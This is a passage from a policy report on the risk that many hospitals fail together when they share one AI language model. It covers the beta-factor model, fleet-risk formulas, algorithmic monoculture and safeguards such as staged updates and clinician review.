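where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k hospitals out of 100. This comes to about 8 in 100 million.

With β = 0.5, there is a 0.5% chance each year of a shared fault that stops all 100 hospitals. Each hospital also has a separate 0.5% chance of failing on its own, but ten separate failures in one year are unlikely enough to ignore. The chance of ten or more hospitals failing in a year is therefore about 0.5%, or once in 200 years, which is about 65,000 times the chance if all failures were independent.

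In both cases, every hospital correctly reports a risk of 1%, so the expected number of failures across the 100 hospitals is one a year. With β = 0.5, half of this expected number comes from separate failures and half from the rare year in which all 100 fail.

| How the failures are related | Expected failures a year | Chance of ten or more | Chance of all 100 | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
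| Independent (β = 0) | 1 | 0.000008% | Practically zero | 37% |
| β = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 37% |
| β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 40% |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 60% |
| β = 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Ten groups of ten, each group failing together | 1 | 9.6% | Practically zero | 90% |

Raising β from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the chance of ten or more failures by about 1,300, while raising β from 0.01 to 1 multiplies it by only another 100. So whether the hospitals share a serious fault at all matters more than whether β is 0.3 or 0.6.

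The last column shows that the more the hospitals' failures coincide, the more years pass with no failures at all, so judging a system by its record can be misleading.

The last row might be ten regions that each have their own cloud service. A failure of all 100 hospitals is now practically impossible, but the chance of losing ten or more at once is nearly 10% a year, far higher than with one shared service. This is close to the maximum, because if one hospital fails per year on average, ten or more can't fail together in more than one year out of ten. Without other information, a hundred honest reports of a 1% risk are therefore consistent with any chance of losing ten or more hospitals at once, from zero to 10% a year.

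The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared fault hits everyone, but real ones often don't. The CrowdStrike crash coincided with disruption at about a third of the hospitals that researchers could scan. If each shared fault stops a third of the hospitals, such faults must be three times as frequent to keep each hospital's risk at 1%. The chance of ten or more failures then rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, while the chance of all 100 failing falls to almost zero.

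### Why no hospital can estimate β

A hospital with a 1% yearly risk of serious failure will have one such failure per century, on average. Its own log would look the same whatever the value of β, because β depends on whether the other hospitals failed too. An investigation can help a little if, for example, the vendor admits that a faulty update caused the failure. The hospital would then know that this failure was shared, but an estimate of β from one failure can only be 0 or 1.

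Combining the records provides only limited evidence about shared failures. If β is 0.5, the 100 hospitals should expect about five separate failures in ten years, with a 95% chance of no shared failure. A national body with perfect records would therefore probably see only unrelated incidents, and could easily conclude that β is zero. Ten years without a shared failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every four years. Showing that shared failures happen less than once in 200 years would take about 600 years without one.

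Smaller incidents, such as brief outages and minor errors in letters, are common enough that an assessor can measure how often they coincide. The assessor can do the same with results on test cases. The correlations that researchers have measured for language models, several of which are near 0.5, may not be suitable values of β for the hospitals, because they describe ordinary answers and trades, and nobody knows whether serious failures are correlated to the same degree.

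### Pairs of tools and larger groups

Most studies report how pairs of models fail together, which is not enough to work out how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three tools, A, B and C, each write letters for the same four patients.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patients failed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: tools that fail | A, B, C | A | B | C | 1 |
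| Second trial: tools that fail | A, B | A, C | B, C | None | 0 |

In both trials, each tool fails two patients and each pair of tools fails one patient together, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But in the first trial one patient gets three bad letters, and in the second no patient does.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and measures how much it matters. On 330 competition-style mathematics questions, all 67 language models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, so the language models all failed together about two and a half times as often as predicted. A more elaborate version that used each pair's own correlation predicted only 2.3%.

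The 5.2% is based on only 17 questions, so its plausible range runs from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 could also be mistakes in the answer key, which would look like a failure shared by every model. Still, Chen thinks the excess comes from a group of cases that every model gets wrong, which no pairwise figure can represent. The βp term in Fleming's model represents such a group.

The method of calculating the correlation also matters. The simplest method, which treats right and wrong answers as ones and zeros, gave a correlation of 0.53. With that figure, the same statistical model predicts total failure on only 0.16% of questions. The method that suits the model gave 0.78, which leads to the prediction of 2.1%. An assessor who used the simplest method, as an earlier version of the study mistakenly did, would have understated the risk by a further factor of 13.

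### The Federal Reserve monograph

The fullest mathematical treatment comes from two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start with the risk of one AI agent and build up to a "fleet" of many agents on one model. Their measure of a bad year is *expected shortfall*, the average harm over the worst years, for instance the worst 1%. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

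*M × p / w + μ*

where M is the harm to each agent's users when a shared fault strikes, p is the yearly chance of such a fault, w is the share of years that count as worst, and μ is the average harm from local causes. The formula holds as long as p is no larger than w.

For the hospitals with β = 0.5, if each failure counts as one unit of harm, then M = 1, p = 0.005 and μ = 0.005. With w = 0.01, the formula gives 0.505. Averaged over the worst 1% of years, about half the hospitals fail. If the failures were independent and there were very many hospitals, 1% would fail, the same as in any other year. Like the risk floor, the formula does not depend on the fleet's size.

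One of the monograph's examples is hospital triage assistants that all run on one clinical model. An update, or a change in the kinds of patients who arrive, makes every assistant less accurate at once. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that adding assistants gives no safety margin. They also argue that requiring a clinician to sign off urgent decisions helps patients, whereas faster audits come too late for those already treated on bad advice.

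A second result concerns failures that spread from one agent to another. Suppose each agent passes its output to four others, and each recipient has a 20% chance of being misled by a bad output. Each failure then causes 0.8 further failures on average, and the chain dies out. At 30%, the average is 1.2, and one failure can reach about 31% of the fleet. The threshold is exactly 1 in an idealised network where agents are linked at random. Hospitals are not linked at random, so their threshold may differ. These chains will matter more as one institution's AI output becomes another's input, such as when a referral tool reads a discharge letter written by AI.

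Agents can also fail together without sharing a model, if they copy one another more under pressure. In that case, the usual advice to use different models doesn't help. The paper assumes that agents behave this way, and says that experiments could test this assumption.

The monograph's conclusions are stronger than its evidence. Its central claim is that only prevention, or removing what the agents share, can reduce the shared part of irreversible harm. That follows from an assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action, and the monograph concedes that the result weakens if review sometimes can. Review can do so when, for example, a clinician reads a discharge letter before it is sent.

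Every value in Nagaraj and Lee's monograph is illustrative, and they call estimating the real ones the central open problem. The parameter that matters most is the hardest to estimate, because an organisation may have seen "zero or one fleet-wide events" in its whole history. Nagaraj and Lee recommend asking experts for plausible values, assuming pessimistic ones, and checking how much the result changes. They also warn that totals alone aren't enough to distinguish failures with a common cause from failures that spread. Telling them apart requires deliberately changing the system, for example by altering which agents can message which others, and observing the effect.

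### A procedure

Nuclear regulators have already debated local versus combined assessment. Most nuclear sites have more than one reactor, but the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, says that safety assessments have mostly covered one reactor at a time, and that assessors often estimated a whole site's risk by adding up the reactors' risks or combining them in some other simplistic way. In 2011, several reactors at Fukushima had accidents at the same time. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments*, such accidents can strain shared equipment and the people and supplies needed for the emergency response. Experts have since been working out whether the traditional assessments are enough or whether a site needs its own assessment.

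For AI, a combined assessment could have seven steps.

1. *Register every use and what it depends on.* Each deployer lists the task, the number of uses a month, the product, the base model and version, the cloud region, the reference documents and how updates arrive. Software that combines or routes answers belongs on the list too. As *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out, when several AI agents vote on an answer, the failure rate can't fall below that of the voting rule.
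2. *Group the uses by component.* One use will belong to several groups. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, treats this as a key step for equipment and groups parts that could fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.
3. *Test each group on common cases.* This is the test with invented patients, which counts how many people every deployment fails.
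4. *Run three scenarios for each large group:* a faulty update, an outage and a permanent withdrawal.
5. *Pool the incident reports,* with the date, the model version and the number of uses.
6. *Set a limit for joint failure,* in terms of how many institutions may fail at once, for how long and how often.
7. *Reassess whenever the shared model changes.* Nagaraj and Lee treat a new version as a reason to validate the whole fleet again. For a minor update, rerunning the common cases may be enough.

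For the hospital, the referral office and the ambulance service, the register might look like this.

| Use | Base model | Cloud region | Reference documents | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: discharge letters | Model A, June version | Region 1 | National drug guideline | Immediate |
| Referral office: ranking referrals | Model A, June version | Region 2 | National referral criteria | After two weeks |
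| Ambulance service: leave and pay | Model A, June version | Region 1 | Staff handbook | Immediate |

All three would repeat an error in the model. Only the hospital and the ambulance service would lose access to the model if Region 1 failed, and they would also get a faulty update on the first day. The referral office would get the update two weeks later. Someone else may find the fault by then, but that would help the office only if somebody told it.

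Calculating the scenarios is mostly multiplication. For the update that leaves pending test results out of discharge letters, suppose all 139 trusts on the Federated Data Platform use the tool for 20 letters a day each, or 2,780 in total. If 5% of the patients have a result pending, 139 letters a day omit one. If clinicians notice four out of five omissions, about 28 faulty letters a day still go out. After ten days there are about 280 patients to find and recall, but the average trust has only two of them, which would not alarm most hospitals.

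When estimating the effects of a withdrawal, the assessor should include the work of testing a replacement. If each of the 139 trusts spent 250 hours checking 3,000 new letters, they would use nearly 35,000 hours of clinicians' time in the same few months. If the trusts shared one main check, it would take 250 hours, and each trust would then need only a smaller check on its own patients and workflow.

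The limit should be set for a specific number of institutions because, as the ten regions showed, an arrangement that protects very well against losing 100 hospitals can still protect poorly against losing ten. Suppose shared faults may stop all 100 hospitals no more than once in 1,000 years. In the beta-factor model, βp must then be at most 0.1%, so if p is 1%, β can be at most 0.1. If nobody can show that β is that low, a cautious assessor would assume β = 1. The hospitals would then have to reduce p to 0.1% or rely less heavily on one component.

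### Putting the pieces together

The assessor can then combine the local estimates and the scenarios:

*expected harm = sum of the harm from local causes + sum over shared components of (yearly chance of a fault × harm if the whole group fails)*

This calculation is easy to get wrong in two ways. One mistake is to add a separate line for the common faults, which counts them twice because each hospital's reported 1% already includes its share of them. To avoid this, the hospitals have to say which causes they included. The other mistake is to use local estimates for the harm in the second sum. That harm has to come from the scenarios, because a local estimate may assume that the neighbouring hospitals are working.

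The assessor should also check the total against actual outcomes. Nagaraj and Lee propose estimating the risk twice, once from the parts upwards and once from a few overall indicators, such as how concentrated the fleet is on one model and how long ago anyone last checked that model. If the two estimates keep differing, the register is probably missing something. In their simulation, the indicators explained 95% of the variation in risk when they covered everything that mattered, and 53% when one hidden cause was left out.

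The hundred independent hospitals and the hundred connected ones have the same expected number of failures, one a year, so expected harm alone would not distinguish them. The assessment therefore has to report the joint failures separately, with a range for each.

### What pooling adds

Suppose a tool seriously harms someone in 1 out of 10,000 uses. A hospital that uses it 500 times a month will see one case every 20 months on average, and has a 55% chance of seeing none in a given year. When a case occurs, the hospital will have nothing to compare it with and may well attribute it to bad luck. A hundred such hospitals together use the tool 50,000 times a month and see five cases a month on average. Someone who reads all five reports together might notice in the first month that every patient had been transferred from another ward.

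Pooling also makes it possible to detect a change in the rate. If an update doubles it, the hundred hospitals go from five cases a month to ten. At the old rate, a month with ten or more cases would occur about once every two and a half years, so one such month justifies a call to the provider, and two in a row would be hard to attribute to chance. A single hospital would go from one case every 20 months to one every ten, and would need years to notice.

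These figures assume that staff recognise and report every case, which they won't. If they report one in ten, the pool gets a report every two months, while a single hospital gets one only about every 17 years.

Reports are of little use without the number of times the model was used, because five cases could come from 50,000 letters or from 500. They also need to include the model version and the hospital's name. If all five cases come from one hospital, the pooled reports reveal a local problem that an average across all hundred hospitals would have hidden, as happened with the pymetrics data.

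Pooling data in a database works for faults that do a little damage in many places over months. It helps very little with the rare fault that stops every institution on the same day, because that fault is obvious without a database and is noticed too late to prevent the damage. For such faults, the assessment has to rely on the register and the scenarios.

### Who should hold the assessment

Four kinds of organisation could keep the register, run the scenarios and act on the results, but each lacks something important.

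| Possible holder | What it knows | Data it lacks | Powers it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Model versions, update times, its own outages | What staff do with the output, harm to patients, other companies' models | Can't make a hospital report incidents or change how it works |
| Platform operator | The products and activity on its platform | Uses outside the platform, much of the model's inner workings | Can demand from suppliers only what their contracts allow |
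| Sector supervisor | Whatever the law lets it collect from each institution | Samples of the model's output, dependence in other sectors | Outside finance, usually has no authority over cloud or model companies |
| National body | Reports from several sectors, if they send them | Local context, and anything the sectors don't report | Usually can't order a hospital or a bank to do anything |

Only the provider knows about an update before it goes out, so it has to do part of the work no matter who is responsible for the assessment. It should tell the others what is changing, run the common cases first and say which companies it relies on. But because it sells the model, it would be a poor judge of whether too many hospitals depend on it.

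A platform operator is better placed to assemble the assessment. For the discharge tool, that is NHS England, which could start now because it knows which trusts use the tool and already collects usage figures from some of them for another product. But it is less suited to judging the platform, because it chose the platform, pays for it and promotes it.

A sector supervisor seems best placed overall to hold the assessment, because it can require a register from every institution, including those that buy their AI elsewhere. Financial supervisors in the EU already require one for technology contracts, but they would have to add model versions and samples of output. No organisation in English health care has comparable powers over both the trusts and their suppliers, so NHS England would probably have to hold the assessment there, subject to independent inspection.

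The national body's job could be quite small. It would need a list from each sector of the components that many institutions depend on, but not every hospital's files. From those lists it could see when health care, banking and benefits all depend on the same component. It would also have to follow up cumulative harm to one person across sectors, since a health care supervisor, for example, can't see a patient's rejected benefits claim. The tests with invented patients should come first.

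The register will also be a list of the places where one attack would do the most damage. Hospitals and suppliers will be reluctant to hand over this information, with good reason, so the register's holder should publish totals and keep the details confidential.

### Cost, duplication and responsibility

Most hospitals are short of money and staff, and another assessment takes both from patient care. If each trust spends a day on the register, the 139 trusts together spend 139 days, which is less than one year of one person's work. The tests with invented patients take longer, but only about nine hours per trust if the trusts share the work.

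The work is only reasonable if the assessor concentrates it on the uses that could do the most harm. The ambulance service's assistant for leave and pay shares a model and a region with the discharge tool, so it should have a line in the register, but it probably needs nothing more. Nagaraj and Lee would rank uses first by how long the AI acts without a human check, whether the harm can be undone and how far it reaches, and then by what the uses share.

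Duplication is a fair complaint about badly designed rules. A hospital that has already described its discharge tool for data protection and for clinical safety shouldn't have to describe it a third time. Most of the register's entries are already in those documents, and the holder should take them from there. The combined assessment should add only what the local ones leave out. Some overlap is still useful, because a difference between a hospital's own error count and the central one shows that somebody has made a mistake, which nobody would notice with a single count.

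The worry about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because a hospital that knows a national body is watching the model may watch it less, and the national body may assume that the hospital would have noticed any problem. The pre-filled risk ratings in the Cancer 360 template could encourage this. Financial law keeps every firm's duties in place when supervisors take on the system-wide ones, and that is probably the right rule here too. The hospital would be responsible for its own patients and workflow, the provider for what it ships, and the holder for the groups and the scenarios.

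Who can switch the tool off everywhere should be decided in advance. If 30 hospitals report the same omission, the holder may have no power to stop the tool, the provider may want more evidence, and each hospital may be waiting for the others. Naming a person with authority to suspend the tool, and setting a rule for when to do so, would be more useful than a better estimate of β.

### False precision

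The most serious objection is that the numbers are made up. Nobody knows β for any group of hospitals, and estimates based on pairs of models can be wrong by a factor of two or more. A figure such as "0.5% a year" looks far more reliable than it is, and a minister might mistake it for a measurement.

A single figure would deserve this criticism, but leaving β out doesn't avoid the problem. Adding up the local reports as if they were independent sets β to exactly 0, the least plausible value for institutions that share a model, and gives a figure of 8 in 100 million.

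Suppose instead that the experts agree only that β is between 0.1 and 1. The chance that ten or more of the hundred hospitals fail in one year is then between 0.1% and 1%. Even the lower end of that range is 13,000 times the figure for independent hospitals. If the ministry's limit is once in 10,000 years, the hospitals exceed it at every value in the range, so the experts don't need to narrow β further. If the limit is once in 200 years, whether the hospitals exceed it depends on β, and the ministry should either pay for better evidence or make the system safer without waiting for it.

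Much of the assessment doesn't depend on β. An assessor can count how many hospitals run the June version, how many are in Region 1 and how many would ring the same agency for doctors. Even an assessor who couldn't defend any probability could report that one overnight update would reach 139 trusts by morning, and that nobody had tested what the trusts would do.

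## Choosing between diversity, backups and a stronger common system

A ministry that wants to make joint failure less likely can spread its hospitals over several models, give them backups, or improve the model they share. Without intervention, the hospitals will tend to choose the same model. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, argue that each hospital has a moral duty to use the best AI available, because a worse one harms patients, and that none wants to be seen offering an inferior service. They also expect the leading system to pull further ahead, because more users give it more data to learn from. That advantage is less certain for today's language models, whose providers may not be allowed to train on hospital records, but hospitals still have the other two reasons to choose the same model.

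### When a better ranking gives a worse result

Institutions that all adopt the best tool can cause harm even if the tool never breaks down. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate than either employer's own but identical for both. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

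The paper has no fully worked case, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose two employers are choosing from a pool with one outstanding candidate, and the others are equally ordinary. Each employer's own ranking puts her first 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A shared ranking puts her first 80% of the time, second 5% of the time, and otherwise too low to matter. With many ordinary candidates, two separate rankings will almost never put the same wrong person first.

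If each employer uses its own ranking, the first to hire chooses her 70% of the time and the second hires her in 70% of the remaining cases, so somebody hires her in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91% of cases. If both use the shared ranking, the second employer adds very little because it has the same list. Somebody then hires her only when she is first or second on it, which is 85% of the time.

Neither employer is being foolish. The table shows one employer's chance of hiring her, averaged over going first and going second.

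| This employer uses | If the other uses its own ranking | If the other uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 45.5% | 42% |
| The shared ranking | 52% | 42.5% |

The shared ranking is better in both columns, so both employers adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, compared with 45.5% if neither had adopted it. The best joint result is 94%, when only one employer uses the shared ranking, but the employer using its own ranking would gain half a percentage point by switching.

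This happens only if, with the other numbers fixed, the shared ranking puts her first between about 79.4% and 86% of the time. Below that range, one employer does better by keeping its own ranking. Above it, the pair does better with the shared ranking than with two independent ones.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on that list. An employer that hires second then does better with an independent ranking than with the next name on its rival's list. The second condition is that an employer that hires second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since the rival is then more likely to have passed over the best candidate.

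Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates if the rankings come from adding Gaussian or Laplacian random errors to the candidates' true values. With 15 candidates and Laplacian errors, the first condition can fail, and an employer may then do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. In the Plackett-Luce model, also standard, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

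The loss is often small, and is about 4% in one of the paper's examples with two employers. In an example with three employers and four candidates, the difference is negligible, with the average hire worth 0.551 when all three share a ranking and 0.552 when they don't.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible joint result is at most twice what self-interested employers achieve, however many employers and shared rankings there are. In the numerical case above, the ratio is 94 to 85, or about 1.1. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and, roughly, that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without the second assumption, the ratio has no upper limit, so the result gives little reassurance about a shared model with a strong bias against good candidates.

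The employers compete because they want to hire the same person, which isn't true of two hospitals writing discharge letters. Hedden and Raghavan, who defend monoculture against most of its critics, leave medicine to future work. But outages can put hospitals in a similar trap. Suppose supplier A is down one day a year and supplier B two days. A day without the tool does one unit of harm at a hospital whose neighbour can help. If two neighbours lose it on the same day, the harm is 3.5 units in total, or 1.75 each.

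If both hospitals choose A, their combined harm is 3.5 units a year. If one chooses B, the combined harm is 3 units, because the outages almost never coincide. But the hospital on B would suffer 2 units instead of 1.75, so it has a good reason to stay with A. Its own risk assessment probably assumes that the other hospital is working, which makes A look half as harmful as B.

### What a second vendor changes

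A second vendor helps when the first has an outage, provided the two don't depend on the same cloud, which a hospital may be unable to find out. But a second vendor may not prevent errors. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, points out that a backup from another vendor can have the same defect if both vendors build on one base model. One of his examples is a language model that mistakes a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed. Insurers that use this model to read claims could all misjudge their costs, and switching to another vendor that uses it would not correct the error.

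Suppose a hospital's discharge tool and its backup come from different vendors but both run on model A. If the first vendor's own servers fail, the backup keeps working. But if model A leaves out pending test results, both tools will probably leave them out, and if model A becomes unavailable, the hospital loses both.

Blier-Wong recommends a fallback that doesn't use the shared model, such as a cost estimate from the insurer's structured records alone. A hospital's equivalent might be a plain template that copies pending results from the laboratory system. The letters would be cruder, but they wouldn't have the language model's faults. Blier-Wong's paper is a review and doesn't measure how much a shared base model correlates insurers' errors. He proposes an experiment that would replace the shared model with separately trained ones and hold everything else fixed.

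Vendors with different base models are a better bet, although their errors overlap too, as in the trading study by Ross and colleagues.

A second model also doesn't reduce errors unless it is more accurate or checks the first one's work. Suppose the 139 trusts on the Federated Data Platform write a total of 2,780 letters a day, and model A makes a serious error in 1% of letters and model B in 1.5%. If half the trusts switched from A to B, serious errors would rise from about 28 a day to 35, which is about 2,500 more a year.

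In return, the health service would be less likely to lose all its hospitals at once. The hundred hospitals have a 0.5% yearly chance of a shared fault. If half of them moved to a second model with the same risk but separate faults, the chance of losing all hundred to shared faults in one year would fall from 0.5% to 0.0025%, but the chance of losing at least fifty would double to about 1%. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the region could cope with losing fifty at once.

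Another argument for keeping some variety is that people otherwise stop learning about the alternatives, which Hedden and Raghavan find the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulations, people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, always taking whichever has looked better so far. If everyone shares one record, a run of early bad luck can make them abandon the better option. Several groups with separate records identify the better option more often. If every trust picked model A because it was ahead in 2026, nobody would have good evidence about model B in 2028. A few trusts using B might be enough to provide that evidence, since Hedden and Raghavan note that even small amounts of experimentation can prevent the problem.

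### Training models to fail on different people

A provider could also train several models that are each accurate but rarely all get the same person wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether one dataset is enough to train such a set.

The simplest way to diversify the models is to train each on a separate part of the data. If a model trained on one part gets a particular patient wrong with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on separate parts all get her wrong with probability *qᵏ*. With *q* = 10% and three models, that probability is 0.1%. But each part has to be as large as a normal training set, so three models need three times the data.

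The other method trains each model on the same data and changes only the random choices that the training program makes. This helps if those choices caused the error, but not if the data did. The paper proves that it works for *replicable* training methods, which, with the random choices held fixed, usually make the same prediction about a person whichever sample of data they learn from. If *ρ* is the chance that two samples lead to different predictions, the chance that all *k* models fail is at most

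*(2q + √ρ)ᵏ*

for all but a fraction √*ρ* of possible datasets. With *q* = 10%, *ρ* = 1% and three models, the limit is 2.7%, and it holds for at least nine datasets in ten. The true figure may be lower, but replicable training also needs far more data. The paper concludes that splitting is more practical unless somebody needs replicability for another reason.

Neither method can make up for missing data. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, a random training set of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with it. Every model trained on that set may then make the same mistake. To get that chance below 1%, the provider would need about 4,600 patients.

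Another limit is that the adapted versions share a base model, which gives them a common source of error. If the base model makes errors on 5% of patients and later training doesn't correct them, every version will make errors on those same patients. The proofs also cover only yes-or-no predictions, while a discharge letter can be wrong in many more ways.

Even a successful set of diverse models would help some people more than others. Someone who applies to three banks would get three real chances, but a patient who leaves a hospital with a faulty letter wouldn't benefit from another hospital having a model that would have got it right.

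### The clinician as backup

Hospitals already have a reviewer that is not a language model. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure how much protection its clinicians provide before it adopts a tool. Clinicians record their own diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. Evaluators then give the model the same information and score both against an agreed standard. The paper's invented example has 1,000 cases:

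| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but both are wrong in 15, which is 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject a tool if this ratio is above 1.2.

That threshold looks too strict. The clinicians in the example would still have caught 60 of the model's 75 errors, compared with about 68 if the errors were independent, and a backup that catches that many is worth having. The test also needs a very large sample. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. A single hospital could hardly audit 20,000 cases. Spread across 139 trusts, the audit would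 need only about 144 cases from each, but the pooled result could hide a trust where the overlap in errors was much worse.

There is some evidence that clinicians are a better check on a model than a second model is. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases, which found that the models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. But tumours that radiologists struggle to find on mammograms are also hard for AI to find. In a 1986 experiment, 27 independently written versions of one program still failed together substantially more often than expected by chance.

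Clinicians in the proposed audit haven't seen the model's answer, but in daily work they usually have, and their judgments may then no longer be independent of it. In a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in the use of AI. If the clinicians in the example accepted a quarter of the 60 wrong answers they would otherwise have caught, the shared errors would double from 15 to 30, and the audit before launch would not have detected the increase.

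Models can defer to clinicians too. In 58 cases sampled from another trial, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. Researchers analysed this small sample after the trial, but the gap is very large. A hospital that asks a model for a second opinion should therefore not show it the clinician's diagnoses.

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their judgement before they see the model's, and to send disagreements to a second clinician. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, but for a discharge letter the doctor would have to write the whole letter before seeing the draft, which defeats the purpose of the tool. A doctor could instead list the pending tests and changed medicines before opening the draft, which takes a minute or two and guards against some of the most dangerous omissions.

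The hospital would also have to repeat the audit after updates, because a new version can be more accurate on average and still make more of its mistakes on cases that clinicians also get wrong. The scheme is still a proposal. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published this four-way count for a language model that a hospital was about to use.

### Manual fallback, staged updates and fixed versions

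Going back to writing letters by hand works against every kind of outage, including a government order. It also lets a hospital switch off a tool it no longer trusts. Sparrow and Hatherley warn that this fallback becomes less reliable over time, because doctors lose skills they don't practise and new doctors may never learn them. Today's senior doctors wrote thousands of letters without AI, but in ten years the doctor on the night shift may not have. Regular practice would help. If working without the tool takes a trust's doctors five extra hours a day, practising four days a year would take about 20 extra hours.

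*Staged updates* go to a few institutions first and to the rest later. If the update that omits pending test results went to only seven of the 139 trusts for the first ten days, about 14 faulty letters would go out instead of 280. Clinicians at those seven trusts would have caught another 56 omissions, about eight per trust. That is enough to reveal the problem if somebody collects the reports.

Staging is much less useful for rare faults. The seven trusts would write 1,400 letters in ten days, so a fault that affects one letter in 10,000 would have only a 13% chance of appearing.

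Staging also delays corrections. If all 139 trusts already had the omission and the update fixed it, the same ten-day wait would result in about 260 more faulty letters, as many as staging prevented in the first case. The sensible rule is to stage ordinary updates and send urgent corrections to everyone quickly, after running them on the common test cases.

A *fixed version* protects a hospital from changes it didn't ask for, at least until the provider retires it. But Blier-Wong warns that a provider can change how much computation a model uses for reasoning, or other settings, without changing the version name that customers see. The hospital's earlier tests may no longer apply to the service it is getting. A contract that fixes the version should cover the settings too, or at least require notice of changes. A fixed version also keeps its existing faults, so the hospital needs some way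 to accept corrections.

### The case for one well-tested system

Sharing a model has advantages. Blier-Wong notes that when a provider fixes a defect, every institution that adopts the corrected version benefits, and that a common model spreads development costs over all its users. With separate models, each provider has to find and fix its own faults. According to Hedden and Raghavan, discrimination may also be easier to find and correct with a shared model, because the outcomes come from one system instead of the interaction of many.

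A second system is expensive. Sparrow and Hatherley point out that much of the cost of medical AI comes from fitting it into a hospital's records, software and working habits, and a backup requires the same work. The money could otherwise go directly to patients. In theory a hospital could compare the costs and benefits, but Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that anyone can estimate well how likely a given system is to fail or what a second one would cost.

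Improving the shared AI model reduces both the risk that all hospitals fail together and the risk that any one of them fails. In the beta-factor model, the yearly chance that a shared fault stops every hospital is *β* × *p*, where *p* is each hospital's yearly chance of failure and *β* is the fraction of that chance due to shared faults. Halving either number halves the chance that every hospital stops, but only halving *p* also halves each hospital's own risk. If a health service has one budget for safety and can make the shared model twice as reliable, that may well protect more patients than buying a second model.

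Hedden and Raghavan add that a common system can include variety. In their hiring simulations, firms that pooled their separate estimates of 1,000 candidates into one shared ranking chose the best people. Firms that used their estimates separately did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worse. For hospitals, the equivalent would be a platform running several models on each letter and combining their answers. That could reduce errors, but the hospitals would pay for every model and would all depend on the software that combines the answers.

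Testing the common model can't prevent a cloud fault or a government order, and the risk floor remains for any errors that testing misses. For a high-stakes tool on a platform like the NHS's, the best combination is probably one thoroughly tested main model, staged updates, and a standby that uses a different base model and cloud. A few trusts could use the standby every day so that somebody knows how well it works, and every trust should practise working without either model.

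A hospital can't make most of these decisions alone. It can train its doctors and negotiate its own contract. But if it switches to another model by itself, it pays the full cost of switching and barely changes how many hospitals would fail at the same time.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Where the decision has to be taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different base models | Faults and errors peculiar to one model | A second integration and round of tests, and possibly lower accuracy | Platform operator or sector supervisor |
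| Different clouds | Outages at one cloud company or region | Duplicate hosting, and the work of tracing what suppliers depend on | Provider or platform operator |
| Models trained to err differently | Shared errors that come from chance in training | Much more training data | Provider |
| Independent clinician review | Model errors that clinicians would not make themselves | Clinicians' time on every case | Each hospital |
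| Tested manual fallback | Any loss of the tool, or a decision to switch it off | Regular practice and spare staff | Each hospital, with joint drills for the region |
| Staged updates | Common faults that arrive with an update | Slower corrections, and more risk for the first group | Provider and platform operator |
| Fixed model versions | Changes that nobody at the hospital has tested | Old faults persist, and retesting when the version retires | Whoever signs the contract with the provider |
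| Better-tested common model | Errors at every hospital | Central testing, while dependence on one model remains | Provider and platform operator |
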